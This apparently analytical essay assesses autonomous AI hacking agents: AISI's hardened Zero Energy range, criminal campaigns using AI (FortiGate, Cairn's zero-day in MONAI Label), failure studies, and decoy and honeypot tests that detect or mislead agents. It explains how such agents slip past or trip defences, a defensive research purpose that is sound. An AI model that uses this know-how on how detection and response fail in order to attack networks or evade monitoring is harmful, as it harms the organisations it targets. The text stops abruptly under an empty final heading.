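In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

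The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which concerns the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the failure doesn't show how it handles unfamiliar industrial technology. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. With only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be luck, though the first completions of Cooling Tower also suggest that the newer version is more capable.

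How much would defenders have changed these results? Suppose that each step carries a probability $q$ that somebody notices the intruder and throws it out, independently of the other steps. A tool that never fails at any of the 32 steps would then finish with probability

$$(1-q)^{32}$$

At $q = 1\%$ this is 72%, and at $q = 5\%$ it is 19%. Real steps are surely not independent or equally noisy, but the calculation shows that a flawless record on an undefended network is compatible with almost any record on a defended one. AISI's early ranges gave no information about $q$.

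In April, AISI promised ranges with active monitoring, detection software on individual machines and real-time incident response, in which people or programs act on an alarm during the attack. In a later account of models that anyone can download, AISI still said its ranges had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for triggering alerts.

### Zero Energy

AISI kept part of that promise on 1 December 2026, when it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its results from a range with stronger controls than The Last Ones. Earlier ranges had contained a weak path planted for the model to find. Zero Energy had no planted path. Its designers tried to build a secure network and did not know whether anyone could break in.

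The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the protections. The corporate, management and research parts of the network each had a separate system for accounts and permissions. Administrators had to use a dedicated workstation, the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and protective software ran on the machines.

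A model started with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI's only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research part.

| Range | Model | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April version | none |
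| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The run counts for Zero Energy come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of twelve successes in a row, so the true rate could be somewhat below 100%. GPT-6 Astra's rate is a little less certain because its total leaves out runs that didn't finish.

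AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

#### How the models coped

Both successful models got past the controls on a network whose design they could not have read about. According to AISI's report, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in any of its earlier ranges.

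This is learning from feedback rather than recall. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure supports that reading, but only indirectly. The older model was very likely trained on much the same public material about company networks as its successors, so a gap in textbook knowledge doesn't explain well why it failed every attempt while they succeeded every time. A better ability to plan and interpret experiments fits the results better, though AISI didn't test this separately.

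The result is hard to reconcile with a broad version of the second limit, in which a tool fails whenever a target differs from what its model has seen. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports similar evidence from tests on current commercial products. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave the models an objective but no planted flaw or predefined route. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 14% and 15%.

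#### What was missing

Zorz reports a long list of caveats from AISI. The protective software could react automatically, but the range had no security team and no human or AI incident response. This is the most important omission for the second limit, because a model could run experiments for 15 hours and nobody would have read any alarm it set off.

The starting position was also easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantage, and if so, the mistake alone was not enough to guarantee a takeover of the network. But nobody knows whether the newer models would have succeeded every time without it.

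AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The software was also missing security fixes from September 2026 onwards, and the network was small, with no cloud services. In one respect the task was probably harder than attacking a real company, because the network had none of the forgotten old machines that give intruders an easy start. But Zero Energy had no real users, so there were no staff who might notice something odd, as there would be at a real company.

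AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer could do. They may still underestimate what skilled users could do with the models, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have helped.

Constantin reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical". By OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Hardening a target means removing openings, often by following published advice that a model may have read, so a hardened target may still be familiar. Zero Energy followed many such best practices, and the only new part for the models was how AISI had combined and configured them.

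So Zero Energy provides strong evidence about local configuration, weak evidence about private detection rules, and no evidence about business rules or defenders who react. As of early December 2026, AISI does not appear to have published results from a range with real-time incident response.

### The FortiGate intrusions

A criminal campaign from early 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes a Russian-speaking intruder who got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. FortiGate devices are firewalls, which control traffic between a company's network and the internet. The intruder was probably one person or a very small group with low to medium technical skill, apparently motivated by money.

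Amazon did not see the intruder exploit any vulnerabilities in the firewalls. The owners had left the devices' control pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login check. Inside several organisations, the intruder then copied complete databases of login details and looked for the backup systems, which attackers often do before locking a victim's files.

The intruder used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks. In one case, they gave a model a map of a victim's internal network, including working login details, and asked for a plan to reach machines that their existing tools could not. The volume of custom software would normally suggest a well-resourced team.

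The campaign mostly stalled at better-defended targets. Amazon read the intruder's notes on a server open to the public and found one failure after another. Owners had fixed the vulnerability, had closed the connection the attack needed, or were running a version of the software that the attack didn't work on. The notes describe one victim's main systems as "well-protected". The AI's commands were technically accurate, but the intruder struggled to adapt when a target differed from the plan, and usually moved on to an easier target.

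This is good evidence that ordinary defences work against a weak operator, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar controls. The attacks failed because security updates and closed connections left no openings. Both defences are public knowledge, and any model would have known what they were.

Moving on also made financial sense. Hundreds of weakly protected firewalls were still available, so an hour spent on a difficult network would probably have earned less than an hour on an easy one. The intruder's retreat therefore doesn't show that a more persistent attack would have failed. Amazon doesn't say how many devices the intruder tried, so nobody can calculate a success rate for either kind of target.

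The FortiGate campaign also relied on a person to act on the model's plans. The intruder had to carry out much of each plan, understand what went wrong and ask a useful next question. Amazon found that this intruder could not debug a failed exploit or find a creative alternative. In Zero Energy, the agent ran its own experiments and read the results itself. The two cases also involved different models and targets, but newer agents can diagnose failures and try something else, which the FortiGate intruder could not do.

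Intruders may not often need to work out an unfamiliar defence. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. They mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. An intruder, whether a person or a model, has no reason to find out how the harder controls work when there is an easy way in.

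### Would more knowledge have helped?

If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, tools should fail mostly because they lack knowledge. Deng and colleagues studied the causes of failure in 200 unsuccessful attempts, 40 from each of five systems. Two researchers independently labelled what had gone wrong in each attempt, then settled their disagreements.

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
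| Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgot earlier findings | 18% |
| Committed too early to one path | 16% |
| Kept surveying without ever attacking | 12% |
| Could not join successful steps into a full attack | 12% |

The researchers call the failures in the first two rows (42% of the total) capability gaps and the other 58% complexity barriers. With a capability gap, an agent might correctly decide how to attack a website but get the command wrong. With a complexity barrier, the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed but lost track of what it had done or found. For instance, it might find a password early on but no longer have it in its working memory when it reached the login page.

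More knowledge would do little for an agent that forgets what it has found or can't decide when to stop surveying. It should help with the capability gaps, but would apparently prevent less than 42% of failures. When the researchers gave the original PentestGPT the missing manuals and instructions, its score on 104 website challenges rose from 27% to 38%, which cut its failures by about 15%. In their own agent, better tool interfaces raised the score from 54% to 68%, which cut failures by about 30%. The gains may have been limited because fixing one mistake let the agent get far enough to make another.

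The mix of failure types depends on the length of the attack. On the website challenges, which usually take one to three steps, capability gaps accounted for 68% of the failures. On the simulated company network, where attacks take five to ten steps, 79% of the failures persisted whatever tools the agent had. The overall split of 42% to 58% therefore depends on how many attempts came from each test.

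Deng and colleagues trace the complexity barriers to a single cause, agents' inability to judge how difficult a path is while they are on it. Adding a component that estimates difficulty cut the rate of these failures from 58% to 27%. This changed the software around the model without teaching the model anything new about the targets.

These results suggest that the AI hacking tools of 2025 often failed for reasons that would have applied on a familiar network too. They don't directly measure how those tools handle unfamiliar controls, because the missing knowledge was mostly public information about common tools, not an owner's private rules, which no manual could have supplied.

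#### The undocumented protocol

One failure did involve something unfamiliar, the custom game protocol on one of the practice machines. The agent correctly identified the service and began sending it unusual inputs to see how it would respond. It abandoned the path after three failed tries because it is designed to treat repeated failures and a long estimated route as signs that a path is hopeless.

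Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty estimate can't distinguish a hard problem from a new one. Their conclusion that current designs can't handle new problems may have been true of the models they used, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Someone learning an undocumented protocol by trial and error should expect the first three tries to fail, and should judge them by what they reveal. An agent that has to stop after three failures will look incapable of learning even if it could have worked out the protocol in thirty tries. Rerunning the experiment without that rule and with a larger budget would be a sensible test.

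The researchers also entered their agent in a live hacking competition between May and August 2025. It attacked 13 newly released machines whose solutions were not published until the season ended, so it could not have memorised them. It broke into all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two in the hardest category. With these ten, it finished in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. The agent could therefore break into unfamiliar machines of moderate difficulty, but competition organisers design their machines to be solvable, and no security team responds to the attacks.

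All of this evidence is becoming outdated. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend. AISI based the estimate on self-contained exercises without defenders, so the growth may not carry over to live networks.

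### A real limit or an untested one?

One interpretation is that unfamiliar defences do limit AI hacking tools, because greater intelligence can't make up for missing feedback. GPT-5.3-Codex's failure to discover the detection rules in OpenAI's cyber range is consistent with this. Deng and colleagues add that defenders can study how an agent reasons and exploit that reasoning, for example with decoys, although their benchmarks had no active defenders and so didn't test this.

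The other reading is that the limit is mostly untested. GPT-5.3-Codex is several generations old, and a single failed scenario is weak evidence even about that model. Ordinary precautions stopped the FortiGate intruder, and most of the failures in the penetration-testing study came from poor planning or clumsy use of tools. When somebody tested a leading model against a carefully secured and unfamiliar network, it succeeded every time.

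The second reading is closer to the evidence, as long as "untested" isn't taken to mean "false". Zero Energy shows that a private network design won't reliably stop the best models when they have time to experiment. It doesn't show what happens when experimenting risks detection. The theoretical argument for a limit is sound in that case, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. An intruder who never learns the detection rules may still finish before anyone responds, or may avoid breaking the rules by chance.

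AISI could now measure the effect fairly directly by running GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy twelve more times against a security team with private detection rules and permission to respond. It would leave the router mistake in place so that the security team is the only change. If the model's successes fell from twelve of twelve to six of twelve, the usual test would put the probability of a difference that large arising by chance at about 1.4%. At the median cost per run, the model would account for about $2,000 of the total bill. The security team would cost more, because it would have to keep watch for about 185 hours over twelve runs of 15.4 hours each.

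## Do they repeat the same techniques, and does that get them caught?

AI hacking tools do repeat the same techniques, and in most published tests they set off alarms. The alarms often did little to stop them. In ten simulated attacks on a company network, the defenders noticed seven of the intruders, but the intruders took over at least two machines in all ten.

### Why repetition is expected

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation and usually picks one of the more likely ones. Training makes a step likely if people have often written about it in similar situations, so a model asked to survey a network tends to begin the way most manuals do. Training that rewards success can strengthen this tendency, because a model that succeeds with one approach learns to use it more often.

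When many operators use the same model, its habits appear in all their attacks. If intruders choose method $i$ with probability $p_i$, two unrelated intrusions use the same method with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

If intruders are spread evenly over ten methods, two intrusions will use the same method 10% of the time. If they all use a model that picks one method 80% of the time and two others 10% of the time each, two intrusions will match 66% of the time. A defender who writes a rule for the most common method will then cover 80% of intrusions.

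Operators also share scaffolds. ARTEX was free to download, and different criminals ran campaigns on it in the autumn of 2026, according to CJ Moses of Amazon. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that the developer withdrew the original in October but modified copies are circulating. Many scaffolds use the same standard programs for scanning networks and guessing passwords, which leave similar traces whoever runs them. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) blame shared training data and tools for the nearly identical traces their agents left.

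Some of the repetition comes from the task itself. Any intruder, human or AI, who knows nothing about a network has to explore it first. If a test finds that AI agents begin in similar ways, researchers need to compare them with human testers on the same network to tell how much of the similarity comes from the model.

Repetition makes an attack easier to detect but harder to trace to whoever is behind it. If a hundred groups use the same tool in the same way, one detection rule may catch them all, but it won't help investigators tell them apart.

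### Signatures, tools and behaviour

Defenders can recognise a particular file, a particular tool or a way of behaving. Freshly generated code mainly weakens the first of these.

If a model writes a new program for each victim, each file has a new fingerprint, so lists of known fingerprints won't include it. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, reports that more than 70% of the exploits aimed at AI software that Amazon's decoys recorded in 2026 had not appeared in Amazon's data before. Models did not necessarily write these exploits, and many would have been new whoever wrote them, because AI software is itself new and attempts to exploit it rose about ninefold between the first and third quarters.

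Signatures still detect agents that run standard programs instead of writing their own. In the experiments by Balassone and colleagues, the defenders noticed the intruders mostly from familiar patterns of network scanning and long series of failed logins.

Each tool has its own patterns, such as how many requests it sends at once and the order of its tasks. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an intrusion in which a tool of that name made 56 requests to Amazon's cloud in 141 milliseconds. A language model could hardly have considered each request separately at that speed, so ordinary software very probably sent them as a batch. The burst is therefore a sign of the tool rather than the model inside it. Using a new exploit would not remove such a sign if the software around the model stayed the same, but a detection rule based on it may fail against a modified copy or a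 different tool running the same model.

Behavioural detection depends least on the attacker's code. Any program that copies a customer database has to read it, so a rule that flags unusual reading works the same way however new the program is. Faisal relays Amazon's view that tactics have changed little. Intruders still look for exposed credentials, badly configured services and accounts with more access than they need. The drawback is false positives, because backup programs also read whole databases and administrators' scripts work faster than a person could.

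Explanatory comments in code, which helped Google recognise an AI-written exploit, help analysts identify an author after an attack but are unlikely to raise an alarm during one.

#### Telling a model from a script or a person

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), a study from Palisade Research, looked for AI agents by testing both adaptability and speed, since scripts are also fast and people can also adapt. The researchers ran decoy servers that gave visitors questions and instructions. A simple script can't answer a question meant for a person, so a visitor that answered one faster than a person could was probably an agent.

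By early 2025 the decoys had recorded about 8.1 million attempts to break in, and the researchers had picked out eight possible agents. A test that wrongly flagged one ordinary attempt in 100,000 would have produced about 81 false alarms, ten times the number of possible agents. Agents are surely much more common now, which makes the same test more useful. But a defender who wants to stop an intrusion may not need to know whether the intruder is an AI agent.

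### Agents posing as five state hacking groups

Security analysts keep profiles of state-backed hacking groups in a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK, which lists the techniques each group has used. They attribute new intrusions partly by comparing them with these profiles. Balassone and colleagues asked one model to imitate five of these groups to test whether agents would reproduce the differences between them or attack the same way whichever group they were imitating.

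The five groups chosen were two Russian military intelligence units, Russia's foreign intelligence service, a Chinese group and North Korea's Lazarus Group. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and its instructions summarised the catalogue's page on the relevant group. The defender was a second agent, running either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model. The defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attack began, then watched the logs and could block addresses, lock accounts and isolate services. The attacker had about five and a half hours.

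Combining the five groups, two defenders and two cyber ranges gave 20 experiments. One range simulated a technology company with about 20 machines, where an intruder could move around fairly freely and several systems still had default passwords. The other, a military exercise, simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines in total, divided into closed-off sections.

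| Range | Defender | Machines taken over per run | Attacker noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 2 to 8 | 4 of 5 runs |
| Company | alias2-mini | 6 to 12 | 3 of 5 runs |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 5 of 5 runs |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0, except 2 in one run | 1 of 2 runs with a result |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten company runs as compromises and all ten military runs as successful defences or stalemates, but one company run doesn't meet their definition of a compromise, which requires control of the central account system or at least three machines. In that run, the attacker took only two machines and got no further. They count as a defence a military run in which the attacker also took two machines, after the defender's session had ended.

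The large difference between the ranges may have little to do with the defenders. In earlier work on the same ranges, an unopposed attacker needed about 4 hours to take over the company and about 48 to take over the military network. With only five and a half hours, the attackers would probably not have finished the military range even without defenders. Balassone and colleagues, however, think more time would not have helped, because the agents had run out of promising paths and were repeating the same scans.

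#### Could anyone tell the groups apart?

The agents reportedly opened all 20 attacks with the same three techniques, scanning for machines, listing their services and guessing passwords. However, the list of techniques for one military run omits scanning for machines. The catalogue's categories are also broad, so two intruders who both "guess passwords" may go about it quite differently. Human attackers starting from nothing might also have used all three techniques.

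The agents began to differ once they had got further into the company network. The one imitating a Russian unit reused stolen login data in a way the real unit is known for, and the one imitating the Chinese group intercepted passwords as people typed them in. But in eight of the ten company runs, the agents took over the defenders' own management software and used it to control other machines, a technique that appears in none of the five profiles. That looks like a trait of the model or its scaffold, though it could also be a result of the network's setup, since nobody had changed the software's preset password.

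On the company range, between 55% and 80% of the techniques each agent used appear in the profile of the group it was imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that an analyst could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. But the study doesn't compare each agent's techniques with the profiles of other groups. Many techniques appear in several profiles, so an agent imitating Lazarus might match a Russian unit's profile almost as well. The researchers also write that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles", because the agents used at most about a third of the relevant techniques on each group's list. That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that an analyst could mistake the agents for the real groups.

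The study ran each combination of group, range and defender only once. If the same agent imitated the same group twice, the two attacks might differ as much as attacks by two different groups. To settle this, the researchers could run each imitation ten times and ask analysts to sort the logs without being told which group each one imitates. They would also need to test other attacker models and scaffolds, because the study used only one of each. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the scaffold and the smaller defender model.

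#### Detection and outcome

Detection took between 8 minutes and about two hours. The text mentions three runs in which the defender never noticed the attacker, but the detailed results show four. Another three runs have no measurement.

The attacker that was detected fastest still took over all 12 machines it counted as targets, including the defender's own. In another run, the agent imitating Lazarus took control of the whole company network within 84 minutes without the defender noticing anything. On the military range, one attacker went unnoticed but made no progress. The most effective measure was changing the preset passwords on security tools before the attack. Attackers did much less damage where defenders had done this.

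The unnoticed attacks on the company are evidence against the strong form of the third limit, that defenders always recognise these tools. The evidence is fairly weak because the defenders were AI agents from early 2026 that had not studied the attacker's earlier work. None of the attackers made much effort to hide. Balassone and colleagues saw no disguised traffic and no attempts to cover tracks, even from agents imitating groups known for both. The agents instead used software the defenders trusted, which made their commands look like ordinary administration.

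### Amazon's 94 actions

In December 2026 Amazon described an intruder that was probably an AI agent. The evidence came from MadPot, Amazon's network of tens of thousands of decoys. One decoy posed as an MCP server, which connects AI models to outside tools, and offered fake tools that appeared to hand out cloud credentials and run commands.

According to Faisal, the visitor asked for the list of tools and read their descriptions. It identified the tool that returned credentials 348 milliseconds later. Within ten seconds it had tested the credentials and opened a second connection. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It explored storage and user accounts, arranged to keep its access, and tried five ways of copying out the fake data, switching when one failed.

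Amazon reached its conclusion by elimination. A person would have needed much longer to understand tools they had never seen, and an ordinary script would not have been able to use them. But the company had only "moderate confidence", since a carefully written script could have been just as fast.

The timing of the attack supports the agent theory. The actions were about eight seconds apart on average, but Antipov reports that around a quarter came within half a second of the previous one, while the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed tactics. There is no obvious reason for a fixed script to pause before changing its approach. A person supervising an agent might produce the same pauses, though, so the timing doesn't prove that the intruder worked alone. The lack of errors is weak evidence by itself, because a tested script doesn't make typing mistakes either.

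The intruder also spent nearly 13 minutes stealing from a fake server, apparently without realising it was fake. This fits Deng and colleagues' argument that agents can't tell a real service from a convincing trap. But it is poor evidence of how often agents get caught. Everything on the server was a decoy, so Amazon would have noticed any visitor, and it can't count the agents that never touched its decoys.

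### Decoys against ARTEX

Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, measured how often agents touch them in a more realistic setting. It built a copy of a company's Amazon cloud account with real weaknesses in it, gave the agents an account with limited permissions, and let them look for ways to gain more access or reach protected data. The agents ran on a modified copy of ARTEX with six different models. Tracebit planted nine traps among the real resources. These traps, which it calls Context Bombs, raise an alarm and also try to mislead the agent. One was a fake security report that described the resources that really were vulnerable as decoys.

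The agents touched a decoy in all 59 runs, usually within five minutes.

| Model | Median time to first decoy | Runs that reached a goal | Median time to first goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
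| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | none of 10 | – |

A tool that touched a decoy in 95% of runs would have about a 5% chance of touching one in all 59 runs, so the true rate in this environment is probably above 95%. The rate could be very different elsewhere, because it depends on how many decoys there are and how widely the agent searches. GPT-6 Astra took much longer than the others to touch a decoy, but the median time doesn't show whether it was more careful or just slower.

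A screenshot that Tracebit published gives an idea of how widely ARTEX searches. The tool had tested 248 of 349 items on its list. If a tool tests $k$ of $N$ items at random and $d$ of them are decoys, it touches at least one with probability

$$1 - \binom{N-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

With $k = 248$ and $N = 349$, a single decoy would catch the tool 71% of the time, and three would catch it about 98% of the time. Real agents don't choose at random, so a tempting decoy should do better than this and a dull one worse. Even so, nine decoys were enough every time, which is hardly surprising for a tool that tests most of what it can see.

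The traps also seem to have stopped most of the attacks. The agents reached a goal in 58 of 60 runs without decoys, but in only 11 of 59 with them. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and much larger than an alarm alone could produce. The effect may not last, since the traps were new to the agents and developers can adapt their tools to them. Tracebit rightly scores its techniques on whether they stop an agent or only slow it down, but the company designed the traps, the network and the scoring itself.

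#### Other tests of decoys

Trapster, another decoy seller, reported a similar result in October 2026. In *We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab*, Schoenhentz (2026) connected a decoy to a firewall on a deliberately vulnerable practice network. The agent touched the decoy during its first scan, and the firewall blocked its address without anyone intervening. This shows that a quick automatic response can work, but not that agents are easier to catch than people, because a person who ran the same scan would have touched the same decoy.

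The closest thing to an independent check comes from the security firm NebuSec, which published seven research decoys designed to detect ARTEX and attack it in return. The decoys exploit the fact that ARTEX opens whatever a target sends it. In *ARTEX Honeypots*, David (2026) reports that six of them ran NebuSec's code inside the agent's own container in 33 of 36 lab runs, and that the seventh did so in all eight of its runs.

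NebuSec's result shows what a defender can do after studying a shared tool, but it is specific to that tool. The researchers tested version 0.3.15, and a developer could fix the weakness in the next version. David warns that the lab figures are not a real-world success rate.

These results support the claim that current agents touch decoys very often. None of them includes human testers on the same network, so they don't show whether agents touch decoys more often than people would.

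### From an alarm to a response

Suppose that each action in an attack has an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm. The chance that Amazon's 94 actions would raise at least one is then

$$1 - 0.99^{94} \approx 61\%$$

This is very sensitive to the chance per action. At 0.1% the total falls to 9%, and at 5% it rises to 99%.

It is also doubtful that the actions are independent, because similar actions tend to be caught or missed together. If the defender has a rule that detects password guessing, the first few guesses will set it off and so will the next few hundred, but without such a rule a thousand guesses may raise no alarm. Suppose the 94 actions fall into ten kinds, and there is a 1% chance that the defender watches for any given kind. The chance of at least one alarm is then only $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%.

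The chance of at least one alarm ranges from 1%, if either every action in an attack triggers an alarm or none does, to 94%, if no attack triggers more than one. The average is 0.94 alarms per attack in every case, but they may be spread over many attacks or concentrated in a few. An agent that repeats the same kind of action will tend to concentrate them, so the 61% figure overstates how much risk the intruder adds by doing more of the same.

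Someone also has to pick out the real alarms from the false ones. Tracebit cites an intrusion in which an ARTEX agent produced 240 log events, and comments that "loud is different from caught". If a rule flags 1% of an intruder's actions and 0.1% of legitimate ones, a company with a million legitimate actions a day gets 1,000 false alarms daily, and a real one is easy to miss. Decoys mostly avoid this problem.

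Then there is the time that the response takes. At Amazon's pace of one action every eight seconds or so, an intruder completes $m$ further actions while the defenders are responding. An alarm therefore has to come within the first $94 - m$ actions to be of any use, and the chance of that is

$$1 - 0.99^{94-m}$$

| Time needed to respond | Chance of stopping the attack before it ends |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
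| 5 minutes | 44% |
| 10 minutes | 18% |
| 13 minutes | 0% |

The table still assumes independence, which is doubtful. It also favours the defenders, because an intruder may do the worst damage long before the last action. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, describe a real attack on an Amazon cloud account in November 2025 in which the intruder gained administrator rights within eight minutes. A team that takes ten minutes to respond would have been too late to prevent this, even if the first action had raised the alarm.

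Tracebit's figures are more encouraging for defenders. With GPT-5.6 Cyber, the median first contact with a decoy came about 11 minutes before the only successful run reached its goal. With GLM-5.3, the most successful of the six models tested, the median first contact came about 45 minutes before the median time to reach the goal. But the decoys in these runs also misled the agents, so ordinary decoys that only raise an alarm might give defenders less time.

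Automatic responses can keep up with an agent, as Trapster's firewall did, but they can also do damage. In the experiments by Balassone and colleagues, one AI defender locked itself out while securing the network, and another caused five incidents of its own by being too aggressive. A third left a password in a readable file, and the attacker found it.

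## What do real intrusions show about the three limits?

Attackers' agents have found and exploited at least one zero-day during a real intrusion, so unknown vulnerabilities are no longer a firm limit outside the laboratory either. The known cases contain little evidence about unfamiliar defences, because the intruders usually got in through ordinary weaknesses. The cases also can't show how often defenders catch AI tools, because investigators learned of many of these attacks only because an operator had left a server open.

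### The Cairn campaign

On 10 September 2026, Amazon's investigators found a Cairn control panel that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Cairn's developer describes it as a general-purpose engine for finding a path from a starting point to a goal, according to Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*. The panel held the operator's prompts and the agents' output, so Amazon could follow each step of the attack, including those that failed.

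The campaign had begun two days earlier and lasted about 48 hours. The operator gave the agents a list of internet addresses belonging to East Asian universities outside mainland China and told them to "obtain shell access", which means gaining the ability to run commands on a machine. The agents chose the methods themselves. Amazon believes with moderate confidence that the operator has links to China, based on the Simplified Chinese prompts, the clock settings and the choice of targets, but it has not named a group or a government.

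#### Two long failures

*Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the campaign failed. At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours and 148 actions on a server running Redis, a widely used database program. The database accepted connections without a login, and the agents tried several ways to turn that access into control of the machine. They also attacked another program there with Log4Shell, a well-known flaw from 2021. When none of this worked, they used a server-side request forgery flaw in a neighbouring program to map the internal network, then tried passwords on the services they had found, also without success.

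In another operation, which took more than six hours, the agents collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites, archived pages and research papers. They tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations on a university computing server and other systems on the same network, but none worked.

#### The flaw in MONAI Label

The agents succeeded against a server running MONAI Label, open-source software that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. They listed the functions that the program offers over the network, found one for uploading files, and tested it for path traversal, a flaw that lets an uploader save files outside the intended folder. MONAI Label had this flaw, and the agents were writing files to the server about 11 minutes after they began listing the program's functions.

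The agents gained full administrator access only in a separate, later session, when they used the same flaw to plant a file that the server then ran, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). Greig reports Amazon's warning that such an agent can finish before many security teams have assessed an alarm by hand. That may be true of the first 11 minutes, but a university that noticed the first unexpected files would have had until the later session to disconnect the server.

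The operator stepped in for one session and gave the agents a connection into a second university's network, which ran the same software. Amazon infers that the operator had already used the zero-day to break in there, but has not confirmed it.

Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, because it found no earlier fix, bug report, advisory or catalogue entry. The maintainers confirmed the flaw and corrected the source code on 19 October, nearly six weeks after Amazon found the control panel. As of 21 November they had not released a corrected version, and the newest version users could install dated from 2024.

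Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are using and gave federal agencies until 26 November to patch it. Until a new release was ready, any agency using the program would have had to apply the source-code correction itself or disconnect the server.

#### An old kind of flaw and no login

The discovery is strong evidence that these tools can find unknown vulnerabilities. Most earlier finds came from developers and researchers who had the source code, isolated copies of the program and large budgets. In this case, an intruder's agents found the flaw on somebody else's live server, and the maintainers confirmed it.

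It is much weaker evidence about well-defended software. Path traversal flaws have long been documented, and probably few people had looked for one in a specialised research tool. MONAI Label also requires no login by default, so the agents could use the upload function without an account. With the login turned on, they would have needed a password or a second flaw. They had just tried more than 30,000 login combinations elsewhere without finding a valid one, so an ordinary login check might well have stopped them.

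The campaign hardly tests the claim about unfamiliar controls. The agents had to learn how a particular program behaved, but they got clear feedback, because a file either appeared in the wrong place or didn't. The failed operations ran into ordinary obstacles, such as passwords the agents couldn't guess and services that withstood known attacks. Nothing in Amazon's account points to a private detection rule or a security team that fought back.

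Failures also cost this operator very little. An intruder who would be content with any university on a list needs only one to be vulnerable. If each target has an independent 5% chance of being vulnerable to the agents, the chance that at least one of 50 is vulnerable is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

even though the agents would fail against 19 targets out of 20. The FortiGate intruder, who moved on whenever a target proved difficult, benefited from the same arithmetic.

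#### Conspicuous methods, but no known alarm

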